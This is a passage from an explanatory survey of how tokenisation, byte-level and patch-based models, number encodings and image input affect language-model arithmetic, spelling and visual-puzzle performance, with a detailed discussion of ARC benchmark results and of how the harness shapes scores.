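No one has yet shown that any of the new encodings improves multi-step reasoning. The best results for Abacus, FoNE and BitTokens all come from small models trained largely or entirely on arithmetic, and Kreitner and colleagues leave word problems as an open question. Their model also learned to predict ordinary text while learning arithmetic, and did so better with BitTokens than with the other encodings, so the method doesn't seem to interfere with language.

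More accurate arithmetic would matter most in problems with many long calculations. If errors were independent, the BitTokens model, with 97.8% accuracy, would get ten multiplications in a row right about 80% of the time. GPT-5 without thinking, with 14.2% accuracy, would get two in a row right only about 2% of the time.

But most word problems use short numbers. GPT-4's March 2023 version solved 92% of GSM8K, even though the same tokeniser lowered its score on long additions by about 14 points. Other mistakes have little to do with calculation. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to work out how many flowers each of two sisters planted. The model correctly finds that they planted 10 together and divides by 2 to get 5, but then gives 6 as its final answer. It isn't clear that a better encoding of the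 numbers would have prevented this mistake.

Some of these methods are also harder to adopt than others. Anyone can add commas to a prompt, but Ni points out that Abacus, xVal and BitTokens generally have to be part of a model from the start of training. Kreitner and colleagues list further problems to solve before a commercial model could use BitTokens, including how to recognise numbers in different notations and reproduce their formatting. "1.5" and "1.50" have the same value and so the same bits, but a scientist may write the second to show greater precision.

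A calculator or code interpreter gives exact answers without any of this, and for one long multiplication it is clearly a better choice than 8,749 tokens of thinking. But in the bottle problem, a calculator would divide either 1250 or 864 by 24, whichever it was given. Ni therefore describes tools as moving the difficulty from calculating to understanding what the numbers mean.

Kreitner and colleagues add that every tool call takes time, and that a model can't use a calculator for numbers it works out internally between tokens. These limits matter most when a model has to read a table of many thousands of values and notice which ones are worth calculating with. Encoding each number as one token would make such a table much shorter, but their experiments used lists of at most five numbers.

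## Can models work without a fixed tokeniser?

Models can read text without a fixed tokeniser, and in experiments with up to 8 billion parameters, some match tokenised models trained with the same compute. They usually take bytes as input instead. Computers store each letter, digit or space of English text as one byte, a number from 0 to 255, and characters in most other scripts as two to four bytes. A vocabulary of 256 entries therefore covers every language, and letters are not merged into longer tokens.

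### What reading bytes costs

Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, used passages of 8,192 bytes, which GPT-2's tokeniser turns into about 1,792 tokens. A byte model therefore has 4.6 times as many positions to process. Attention compares each position with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length:

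- bytes: 8,192² / 2 = 33.6 million comparisons
- tokens: 1,792² / 2 = 1.6 million comparisons

When a text has 4.6 times as many bytes as tokens, attention in a byte-level model compares about 21 times as many pairs of positions. The rest of each layer handles positions one at a time, so its computation rises only 4.6 times. If attention makes up a tenth of the tokenised model's computation, the byte version needs 0.9 × 4.6 + 0.1 × 21, or about 6.2 times as much. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) point out in *Byte Latent Transformer* that most of the computation in large models happens outside attention, so making attention more efficient doesn't solve the problem.

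With a fixed compute budget, a developer who switches from tokens to bytes has to train a smaller model. When Hwang and colleagues matched compute and training text, the plain byte model had 210 million parameters and the tokenised model had 760 million. The byte model averaged 44.1% on seven general tests, compared with 53.3% for the tokenised model.

By October 2026, two changes had improved plain byte models. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had their models process four bytes at a time for the first 30% of training, and added information about the bytes just before each byte to its vector. With these changes, byte models predicted text better than tokenised models of the same size, but still worse than tokenised models with the same training compute.

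The team also ran text through the tokenised models' layers four times, which added computation but no parameters. These models closed most of the gap with the byte models in text prediction and answered questions better than they did. Much of the byte models' advantage at equal size therefore seems to come from extra computation rather than from access to letters.

On CUTE, a test of spelling and editing words, a byte model with 200 million parameters scored 99.2%, while a tokenised model with 3 billion parameters scored 80.8%.

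How much efficiency a model loses by using bytes instead of tokens also depends on how it learns. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) found that models that predict the next piece of text recover most of this loss as they grow, but masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden pieces of text, do not.

### Grouping bytes inside the model

Most recent designs reduce computation by grouping bytes into patches. A small encoder reads the bytes and produces one vector per patch, a large main network processes only the patches, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes. If patches average 4.5 bytes, the main network takes about as many steps as it would with tokens.

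The designs differ mainly in how the boundaries are set. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) distinguishes boundaries at fixed lengths, boundaries set by outside rules or signals, and boundaries the model learns. Fixed lengths are simple, but they cut words in arbitrary places and use as much computation on predictable spaces as on dense mathematics.

Pagnoni and colleagues developed the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) mainly at Meta. It uses an outside signal to set the boundaries between groups of bytes, whereas Hwang and colleagues' H-Net learns them. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) made Bolmo by converting an existing tokenised model to bytes. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the byte model's result first, then the tokenised model's. The general tests differ between rows.

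| Byte model | Tokenised model | General tests | GSM8K | CUTE (spelling) | Noisy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLT, 8 billion parameters | Same training compute | 61.1 / 60.0 | – | 54.1 / 27.5 | 64.3 / 56.9 |
| H-Net, 1.6 billion | Same compute and text | 58.2 / 55.5 | – | – | 40.9 / 32.3 |
| Bolmo, 7.6 billion | Olmo 3, the model it came from | 65.5 / 66.3 | 68.0 / 73.1 | 78.6 / 56.9 | – |

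The two comparisons at equal compute don't include mathematical word problems, so they provide little evidence about multi-step reasoning.

### Boundaries where the next byte is hard to predict

BLT relies on a separate byte model with 100 million parameters to estimate how uncertain the next byte is. The measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) × log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of each possible byte v. If 16 bytes are equally likely, the entropy is 4 bits. If one byte has a 99% probability and another has 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. In its basic form, BLT starts a new patch wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold. In "packs the rest into crates", many letters could follow "into", so a patch begins there. After "cra", the ending is easy to guess and stays in the same patch. The main network therefore runs more often where the text is harder to predict.

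BLT's lead on general tests is small, and more than half of it comes from HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. Its 4.3-point lead there amounts to seven problems. BLT was slightly behind on MMLU. Pagnoni and colleagues also lowered the entropy threshold for testing, which improved the scores but made the main network run more often.

The spelling gain is much larger, though uneven. BLT spelled words correctly 99.9% of the time, against 1.1% for the tokenised model, but scored only 11.5% when it had to swap letters. It was worse than the tokenised model at deleting a word from a sentence, scoring 56.1% against 75.5%. Some of the tokenised model's failures may come from the format of its answers. It scored 0% when asked whether a word contains a given letter, and guessing should do better than that on a yes-or-no question.

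The noise test used HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, with the text distorted by random capitals, missing letters and other changes. Meta's Llama 3.1, a tokenised model trained on 16 times as much text as BLT, matched BLT's 64.3% on this test but scored 20.0% on CUTE, which tests spelling. The extra training data made up for the tokeniser on noisy text but not on spelling.

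BLT also did better with some rare languages. It scored 3.1 for translating Amharic into English, against 1.3 for the tokenised model. Both scores are very poor, but the difference fits the suspicion that tokenisers contribute to weak results in Amharic.

The efficiency gain is clearer than any gain in reasoning. With patches of eight bytes, BLT needs almost 50% less computation to process text. A developer can use the saving to build a larger model, since a BLT model with 6.6 billion parameters needs as much computation per byte as a tokenised model with 3.9 billion. The BLT design overtook the tokenised one after about a trillion bytes of training, 2.5 times the compute-optimal amount.

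Longer patches have a drawback that *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) calls patch lag. The main network updates its output only once per patch, so the decoder predicts the later bytes of a long patch from information that is several bytes old.

### Boundaries that the model learns

H-Net needs no separate model to find its boundaries. It compares the vectors of neighbouring bytes, after a learned transformation of each, and calculates

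boundary score = (1 − cos θ) / 2

where θ is the angle between them. Vectors that point the same way score 0. A score of 0.5 or more, which requires an angle of at least 90 degrees, starts a new patch. A yes-or-no boundary gives the training algorithm nothing to adjust gradually, so H-Net blends the vectors of neighbouring patches when it is unsure of a boundary. Training can then move boundaries towards places that improve prediction. H-Net can also repeat the process by grouping patches into larger patches, and this two-stage version is the one in the table.

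The two-stage H-Net overtook the tokenised model in text prediction after 30 billion bytes of training data. Hwang and colleagues trained two versions, each with a tokenised counterpart. The smaller version had the same average test score as a tokenised model nearly twice the size of its counterpart. Gains were also large where standard tokenisers work less well. On a Chinese test of pronoun references, accuracy rose from 59.9% to 66.3%.

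But the results don't isolate the benefit of learned boundaries. A version that cut the text at spaces, which also had more parameters, averaged 57.1%, compared with 56.2% for the one-stage H-Net with learned boundaries. H-Net's encoder and decoder also use a different kind of layer from the tokenised model. Working with bytes didn't make H-Net good at spelling either. Minixhofer and colleagues measured 24.2% on CUTE for the larger two-stage H-Net, below the 27.5% of OLMo 2, a tokenised model of similar size.

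### Converting a tokenised model

Minixhofer and colleagues suspected that byte models were not widely used because researchers trained them from scratch, while the training of leading tokenised models kept improving. To benefit from those improvements, they started from Olmo 3, a tokenised model. They first froze its main network and trained a new encoder, decoder and boundary predictor to reproduce Olmo 3's behaviour. Then they trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical pretraining run.

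Bolmo's boundary predictor uses the next byte as well as the preceding text. A tokeniser has access to the whole word before splitting it, but earlier byte models placed boundaries using only the preceding text. With the extra byte, the predictor reproduced more than 99% of the old tokeniser's boundary decisions.

Bolmo gained 22 points on CUTE, helped by 75 million tokens of similar exercises in its training data. It still beat Olmo 3 after the team trained Olmo 3 further on the same data. Bolmo did worse at mathematics, scoring five points lower on GSM8K and eight points lower on MATH. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of its remaining deficit to the additional training, regardless of input format.

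In programming, Bolmo usually solved fewer problems than Olmo 3 on the first attempt but more within 16 attempts. On HumanEval, its pass@1 was 40.6% against Olmo 3's 49.0%, and its pass@16 was 74.7% against 71.1%. This could mean that Bolmo's answers are more varied, but the team tried only one set of sampling settings.

Baeumel and colleagues found that small models learn addition more reliably when they write one digit at a time, as byte models do. Bolmo's mathematics scores show no such advantage. But GSM8K problems rarely need long calculations, and some tokenised models already write numbers one digit at a time.

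### Larger experiments and the best patch size

*You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes BLT as successful at the scale of 10^22 FLOP. The usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 5 × 10^22 FLOP for BLT's 8-billion-parameter run, about 2,000 times less than 10^26. Work in 2026 has widened the range of experiments rather than increased the size of training runs. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 988 BLT-type models and 320 models with ordinary vocabularies, using at most 2 × 10^21 FLOP for each.

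In experiments on English, loss was lowest when text was split into patches of about four bytes, close to the length of ordinary tokens, and both shorter and longer patches did worse. The best length fell slowly as compute increased, from 3.7 bytes at 10^20 FLOP to 3.3 at 2 × 10^21. Models with ordinary tokenisers showed the same trend. In the largest runs, a tokeniser with 90% of its vocabulary switched off, which cuts text into shorter tokens, did very slightly better than the full one.

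The trend towards shorter tokens can't continue indefinitely. The formula that Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted to ordinary tokenisers gives a best token length of 0.7 bytes at 10^26 FLOP, but no token can be shorter than one byte. The trend supports using somewhat shorter tokens in larger models, but not switching to single bytes. In the researchers' largest runs, models that read one character at a time had a loss of 0.903 bits per byte, compared with 0.848 for the standard tokeniser.

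The study also restates in bytes the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The best number of tokens per parameter depends on how much text each token covers, but about 60 bytes per parameter worked for English across all the tokenisers and patch sizes tested.

### Longer tokens

Developers can instead make tokens longer, so that the model takes fewer steps, but enlarging an ordinary vocabulary soon stops helping. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta made the vocabulary four times larger, but the average token grew only from 3.7 to 4.4 bytes. Ordinary tokens can't extend past a space, so even a vocabulary with every English word would average only 4.68 bytes per token, according to *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025).

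SuperBPE first builds a vocabulary in the usual way, without merging across spaces. It then allows those merges, which adds tokens such as "by the way". The sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way" takes 7 tokens instead of 13.

Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models with the same compute and a vocabulary of 200,000. SuperBPE needed 27% less computation to process text and raised the average score over 30 tasks from 39.8% to 43.8%. Nearly all of that improvement came from the 12 multiple-choice tasks, where scores rose by almost 10 points on average, compared with about 0.3 points on the 18 tasks where the model writes its own answer. GSM8K scores rose from 6.4% to 6.7%, and HumanEval scores fell from 15.9% to 13.4%. The results are good evidence that SuperBPE reduces the computation needed to process text, but they are weak evidence that it improves reasoning.

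SuperBPE also predicts text slightly worse than an ordinary tokeniser, both in Liu and colleagues' main comparison and at every budget that Limisiewicz and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues note that the ranking reverses if one leaves out "the", "of" and "to", which are very easy to predict and which SuperBPE often merges into longer tokens.

Enlarging a vocabulary eventually adds more computation than it saves, because the model has to calculate a probability for every entry at every step. Minixhofer and colleagues found that, for a model with a billion parameters, this happened when the vocabulary reached between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens. Patches have no fixed vocabulary, so they can grow longer without this extra computation.

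### Text as images

A page of text can also enter a model as a picture. Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, cut an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 squares and compressed these into 256 vectors. Each vector can represent several words because it doesn't have to match an entry in a vocabulary. When a page had up to ten times as many text tokens as image vectors, the model reproduced about 97% of the text correctly. At twenty times, accuracy was about 60%.

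*DeepSeek-OCR* tests reading, and some of the model's accuracy comes from using context to guess words it failed to see. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) altered words and sentences to prevent this, and accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%. That is worrying for calculations, because the rest of the sentence about the bottles wouldn't show whether a blurred number was 386 or 336. The model also failed completely at around 10,000 text tokens, although compression should help most with long documents.

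*Glyph* (2025) uses milder compression, about threefold, and tests whether a model can work with the text in addition to reading it. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, it usually came first or second among the models compared. At this ratio, representing text as images seems to save space without an obvious loss of understanding.

Performance falls more in mathematics. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) gave models the same problems as text and as images, and every model did worse with images. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) tested seven models and found that they are much less likely to write out their reasoning when a problem is given as an image. A simple change in training substantially narrowed the gap between text and images, so the gap comes partly from a habit that training can correct.

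Font and size also matter. For one strong model in *VISTA-Bench* (2026), the gap between text and image input was 3.1 points overall and almost zero with large, standard fonts. It grew to 7.7 points with small print and 9.2 with a brush-style font.

### Will learned methods replace the tokeniser?

Hwang and colleagues connect their work to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which learn from data and computation tend to overtake hand-designed components. On this view, the tokeniser should eventually disappear, because it comes from a simple counting procedure that developers fix in advance, whereas a language model learns almost everything else from data.

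Wang and colleagues provide some support, since their plain byte models formed word-like units on their own. When one of these models copied a string of words with the spaces removed, attention in its middle layers concentrated near the ends of words. The researchers then made 7 of its 28 layers work on groups of about four bytes, without retraining, and its test results hardly changed. The same change badly damaged a tokenised model.

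Frontier developers still use tokenisers. In December 2025, a year after BLT had matched a tokenised model, Minixhofer and colleagues wrote that all leading models relied on them. In a November 2026 statement quoted by thezvi, Microsoft said that its new MAI-2 model uses OpenAI's tokeniser.

These choices don't show that learned segmentation would fail in frontier models. A company has to weigh an uncertain gain against the cost of rebuilding its training and serving software, and a reasoning model can already spell words out when a task requires it. Designs that use equal compute can also run at different speeds, because chips handle some operations faster than others, so Minixhofer and colleagues recommend comparing designs by measured running time.

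Converting existing models could reduce the training needed to switch away from a fixed tokeniser. Minixhofer and colleagues subtracted the base Olmo 3 model's parameters from those of a version trained with RL to follow instructions, then added the differences to Bolmo's main network. Without further training, Bolmo's score on IFEval rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the RL-trained Olmo 3's 66.9%. But Bolmo learned its boundaries by copying a hand-built tokeniser, which therefore still influences how it divides text.

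## Do failures on visual puzzles come from reasoning or from perception?

Between 2023 and 2025, models often failed visual puzzles because they misread the picture, but they also failed many puzzles when given an accurate description. Most of the evidence comes from the ARC-AGI puzzles. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

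### A grid as a line of text

An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, show a task whose rule recolours grey shapes by size, with green for two cells, red for three and blue for four. Here is a small grid of that kind and its solution, where 0 is black, 5 is grey, 2 is red and 3 is green:

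```
input     output
00000     00000
05000     02000
05055     02033
05000     02000
00000     00000
```

A person looking at a small grid sees a tall shape and a flat one. A language model receives the same grid as a single sequence, 00000/05000/05055/05000/00000, where each slash stands for a line break. If every digit and line break is one token, the tall shape occupies positions 8, 14 and 20, and the flat shape occupies positions 16 and 17, between two cells of the tall one. The model therefore has to work out that tokens six places apart belong to the same shape, even though some of the tokens between them belong to the other.

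The number of tokens between a cell and the one directly below it grows with the width of the grid. The blogger anokas points out in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* that related digits can be 60 tokens apart. The largest ARC grids are 30 cells wide, so vertically adjacent cells are this far apart if a separator follows every cell.

### The same rule turned sideways

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 easy visual puzzles, all of which a search program with only 15 functions could solve. GPT-4 solved 5 when the digits representing colours ran together and 11 when a bar separated them. This difference is consistent with its tokeniser, which groups digits in threes. GPT-4 solved the most puzzles, 13, when colours were written as words and the prompt included two worked examples.

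To find the cause of the failures, the researchers took tasks with horizontal or vertical shapes and rotated them by 90 degrees. They also built 1D-ARC, a set of similar tasks with single-row grids, so each shape is an unbroken run of tokens. They then used part of the search program to replace the grids with lists of objects and their properties. The table gives the number of tasks GPT-4 solved out of 50.

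| Task | Plain grid | List of objects |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy tasks | 13 | 23 |
| Fill, horizontal | 46 | 48 |
| Fill, vertical | 1 | 49 |
| Pile, horizontal | 32 | 42 |
| Pile, vertical | 0 | 37 |
| Single row, move a block by one cell | 33 | 50 |
| Single row, move a block by three cells | 12 | 49 |
| Single row, recolour by size | 14 | 40 |

The rotated tasks are the clearest evidence that the form of the input can cause failures. Turning the Fill tasks sideways cut GPT-4's score from 46 to 1, although the rule stayed the same. GPT-4 could evidently infer that rule, and did so again when given the vertical shapes as a list.

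Trouble with columns can't explain GPT-4's failures on single-row grids, where it could usually move a block by one cell but not by three. The list of objects helped there too, perhaps because the model no longer had to count repeated tokens.

For models of the time, how a puzzle was represented could matter more than model size. On the 50 ARC tasks, Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters solved none from plain grids and 6 from lists of objects. The 70-billion-parameter version solved 2 from plain grids and 7 from lists.

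However, the lists may have spared GPT-4 some of the reasoning, because deciding what counts as an object can be a large part of solving a puzzle. The search program can divide a grid into objects in several ways, and Xu and colleagues used the one it rated best for solving each task. They had also chosen the 50 tasks because this program could solve them. On all 400 tasks in the ARC training set, lists of objects raised GPT-4's total from 81 to 97, a gain of 4 percentage points, compared with 20 on the chosen 50. Even with the lists, GPT-4 failed more than half of the 50 easy tasks.

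### Larger grids

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 366 of 400 public ARC tasks in December 2024, far more than any earlier model. anokas sorted the results by the total number of cells in each task's example grids and found that earlier models did well on the smallest tasks but struggled above about 512 cells. o3 raised that limit to perhaps 4,096. Most ARC tasks have around 1,000 cells, so a model that learns to handle that size will suddenly solve most of the test.

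In an earlier study, about ten online workers attempted each task, and their success rate did not depend on grid size, which suggests that larger puzzles are not inherently harder. o3 did better than these workers on small grids and worse on the largest.

anokas then enlarged some tasks by doubling every row and column, which leaves the rule almost unchanged. Of 39 tasks that o1-mini had solved on the first try, it solved only 8 in the enlarged form. Some of that drop is chance, since o1-mini doesn't always solve the same task twice. The 39 came from 57 tasks that it had solved in an earlier test, so it had repeated its success about 68% of the time. A fall to 21% is much too large to explain this way.

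Besides misreading the grid, a model can fail by making mistakes as it writes the answer. The answer can take 1,800 tokens, and ARC gives no credit for a grid with one wrong cell. If a model copies each cell correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every cell right in 80% of 15 by 15 grids and 41% of 30 by 30 grids. In several of o3's failures, anokas saw that the model had the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size. These are mistakes in carrying out a rule, and we can't distinguish them from mistakes in perception by scoring the final grid alone.

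anokas draws two conclusions about progress. ARC may have understated how well earlier models could reason, and it may have overstated the advance that o3 made. Both seem right, although handling long inputs precisely is also a useful ability, and o3 acquired it without any change to the format.

### Text, picture or both?

In 2023, Xu and colleagues showed the same 50 tasks as images to an early version of GPT-4 with vision. It solved 2, a worse result than with flattened grids, although images should have helped if flattening caused the failures.

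Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025), in *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, compared text and images more carefully. They asked a model, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe one grid from each of five ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which are harder than the originals. The model did not have to infer any rule. Each description started with 100 points and lost points for features that it missed, misplaced or invented, so a very bad one could score below zero. The table shows part of the small grid above in each text format, with the average score over the five tasks.

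| Format | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | R2: 05000 | 70.6 |
| Columns | B: 05550 | 78.3 |
| Digits with spaces | 0 5 0 0 0 | 73.5 |
| JSON, a format for structured data | [0,5,0,0,0] | 86.0 |
| Images at various resolutions | – | 42.7 to 60.2 |

Every text format scored higher on average than every image format. The errors also follow the model's reading direction. When given rows, the model placed a green cell one column too far to the right, and when given columns, it placed several cells one row too high. The column format keeps the tall shape in the example together (05550) but splits the flat one.

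A vision model cuts an image into squares. If these squares don't line up with the puzzle's cells, one square can cover parts of several cells, and the model may identify a single coloured cell as a block of two or four.

Wen and colleagues then tested whether better perception leads to better answers. On one puzzle, they measured the share of cells the model filled in correctly. The median was about 0.42 with an image alone and 0.69 with rows, columns, JSON and an image together. Combining text with images raised the median by about 0.20 over text alone. They suggest that the model can check coordinates in the text against shapes in the image.

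The study is too small to rank the formats. When the researchers ran one image format twice, its score on the hardest grid was −33 the first time and 45 the second. JSON's 8-point lead over columns comes from only two of the five grids. ARC also requires every cell to be correct, so a median of 0.69 is well short of a solution.

One of the five puzzles shows the limits of a better encoding. Its L-shaped "laser guns" fire beams that bounce off coloured mirrors and change colour. Gemini described the grid perfectly from JSON and from columns, but solving the puzzle also requires thinking of light and mirrors. Wen and colleagues call it perceptually simple but conceptually difficult.

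### Describing first, inferring afterwards

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate perception from reasoning by splitting the task into two stages. First, a model describes each image without seeing the others. Then a model receives the images and all the descriptions, infers the rule and answers. Because the model can't compare images in the first stage, its descriptions can't reveal the rule.

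The experiments used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with 5 by 5 grids. Bongard-LOGO shows two groups of drawings and asks which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the solver works out which objects make a board light up. The same model described each puzzle and then solved it. This was GPT-4o for the first two sets and LLaVA-1.5, a weaker open model, for ACRE. Descriptions raised accuracy from 8.1% to 20.1% on Mini-ARC, from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO and from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on ACRE rose to 82.5%, close to the 93% that GPT-4o achieved alone.

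Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on a sample of tasks and classified each failure. They attribute about 80% of failures to perception. The table combines their categories.

| Puzzles | Perception errors, images only | Reasoning errors, images only | Perception errors, with descriptions | Reasoning errors, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, 50 tasks | 39 | 5 | 24 | 13 |
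| Bongard-LOGO, 100 tasks | 32 | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE, 50 tasks | 32 | 6 | 25 | 7 |

The 80% figure overstates how many failures better perception would fix. Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so a model that misread a grid and would also have missed the rule counts only as a perception error. In the table, descriptions reduced perception errors by 41 across the three sets, but reasoning errors doubled from 17 to 34, so total errors fell by only 24. Roughly two in five of the perception errors that disappeared may therefore have been hiding a reasoning error.

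The descriptions may help with more than perception. Wang and colleagues argue that any gain must come from better perception, because the second stage is no easier than before. But writing a description also lets the model do more working before it answers, which can raise accuracy by itself. A fairer comparison would let the one-stage model write equally long notes about the images. The prompts also gave the model a useful hint for these puzzles by telling it which kinds of features to look for, such as objects, colours and shapes.

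Xu and colleagues' results suggest that much of Mini-ARC's difficulty does not come from reading the images. They gave GPT-4 the Mini-ARC grids as text, which states the colour of every cell exactly, and it solved 35 of 149, or 23%. That is nearly three times GPT-4o's score from images, so reading the picture was an obstacle. But more than three quarters of the puzzles remained unsolved, even though vertical neighbours in these grids are only a few tokens apart. Describing the grids as lists of objects raised the total to 45. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the comparison is rough.

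Wang and colleagues' main conclusion is that a low score on such puzzles is poor evidence of weak reasoning, and it holds up well. But their results don't show that GPT-4o's reasoning was good enough for most of the puzzles it failed. Neither GPT-4o nor LLaVA-1.5 had reasoning training, so the balance between perception and reasoning failures could be different in later models.

### Does understanding of quantity grow with size?

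As they grow up, children learn that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change how much there is. Psychologists call this understanding conservation. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, tested it in 112 models that accept images as well as text. The models received frames from videos in which, for example, someone spreads out a row of coins or pours a liquid. For each video, they had to choose between three answers, such as "the same", "more" and "less". The quantity stays the same in 192 of the videos and changes in another 192 matched to them.

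People answered 98% of a sample of these questions correctly. The models averaged between about 20% and 69%, and guessing would give 33%. Among models with 1 to 76 billion parameters, size accounted for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy on the videos where the quantity stays the same (R² = 0.019).

That number is weak evidence against scaling, because a model can score 100% on these videos by always answering "the same", and many models tend to give that answer. When Luo and colleagues replaced the frames with blank white images, the models answered correctly on these videos 85.7% of the time, compared with about 60% with the real frames. A larger model that makes more use of the images could therefore score lower than a smaller one that ignores them.

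The videos in which the quantity changes are a better test, with an R² of 0.239 (a correlation of about 0.49). Luo and colleagues suspect that larger models are just more inclined to answer that something changed. If so, those models should have done worse when nothing changed, and the R² of 0.019 for those videos gives little sign of that. The more natural reading is that size helped modestly. The sizes compared also stop well short of the largest models. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both videos of a matched pair right more than a third of the time, and all three are commercial models whose developers don't publish their size.

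Whether a failure comes from perception or reasoning depends on the task. In the coin task, a model only needs to count two rows in the last frame, so a failure isn't evidence of whether it understands conservation. In the liquid task, it has to follow the pouring, because it can't compare the amounts directly from the heights in two different glasses.

Luo and colleagues gave 12 of the models written captions of the videos. The models still answered "the same" for number and length, and switched to answering that something had changed for volume and size. Accurate captions should have fixed the problem if the models had only failed to see what happened, so this points to a fault in reasoning. But another model wrote the captions, and it may have misread the videos too. Giving the models more frames didn't reliably help either.

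An analysis of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model suggests more specifically that the model forms an answer from the starting scene and the wording of the question, then fails to update it. When it wrongly answered "the same", it gave more weight to the first frame and less to the later ones than when it correctly reported a change. It was also more confident in these wrong answers than in the correct ones. This fault lies between perception and reasoning, but the evidence for it comes from a single small model.

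### Current scores on ARC

The best systems now solve most ARC puzzles when the grids are written as text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition solved 91.25% of the private tasks, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The winning entry used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Size was not essential, since a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

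ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the benchmark, defines the score for each completed level as

score = (human actions / model actions)²

with a cap of 115%. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needed 10 scores 1%. Wasted moves are therefore very expensive, and a low score can mean that a model finished the game inefficiently.

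At launch, every leading model scored below 1%, including Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the benchmark's standard software. Later models could therefore do well despite the format, but these scores don't show whether they became better at reading the games or at working out their rules.

Some of the progress may also be specific to this type of game. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, about four times the previous record. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, credited stronger logical reasoning. But Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, and in one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games.

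### Same model, different software

The software around a model, or harness, determines what the model receives at each turn. The standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 lets a model save notes for later turns. Another kind, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses old material when the record gets too long.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
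|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI itself measured the higher score for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the adapter also more than halved the cost of testing GPT-6 Astra, from $40,705 to $18,817. Chollet accepts such settings if they are available to every customer and were not designed for the benchmark.

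These gaps come mainly from how much the model retains of what it has already worked out, not from perception or reasoning ability in the usual sense. The model and the games are the same in both columns. With the standard harness, the model may have to infer the same rule repeatedly from its notes, and each extra move this causes lowers its score.

The effect of changing the game state's format is harder to assess. According to ARC Prize (2026), the first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 went to a small open model whose harness converts the game state into Python variables. That system also writes and runs code, so we can't tell how much of its success came from the new format.

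Researchers disagree about whether perception limits scores on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Opus 4.6, with a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, and concludes that reading the game is not the bottleneck. But success in one game doesn't show that the model could read the other, and a harness built for a known game can include hints about what to look for. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance depends on perception rather than planning. However, it compares competition entries limited to one graphics processor for nine hours with commercial models that had no such limit, so differences between the two groups could have many causes. A direct test would give one model the same unfamiliar games in several formats, with the same memory and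 no added strategy.

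## What do tools add that a larger model does not?

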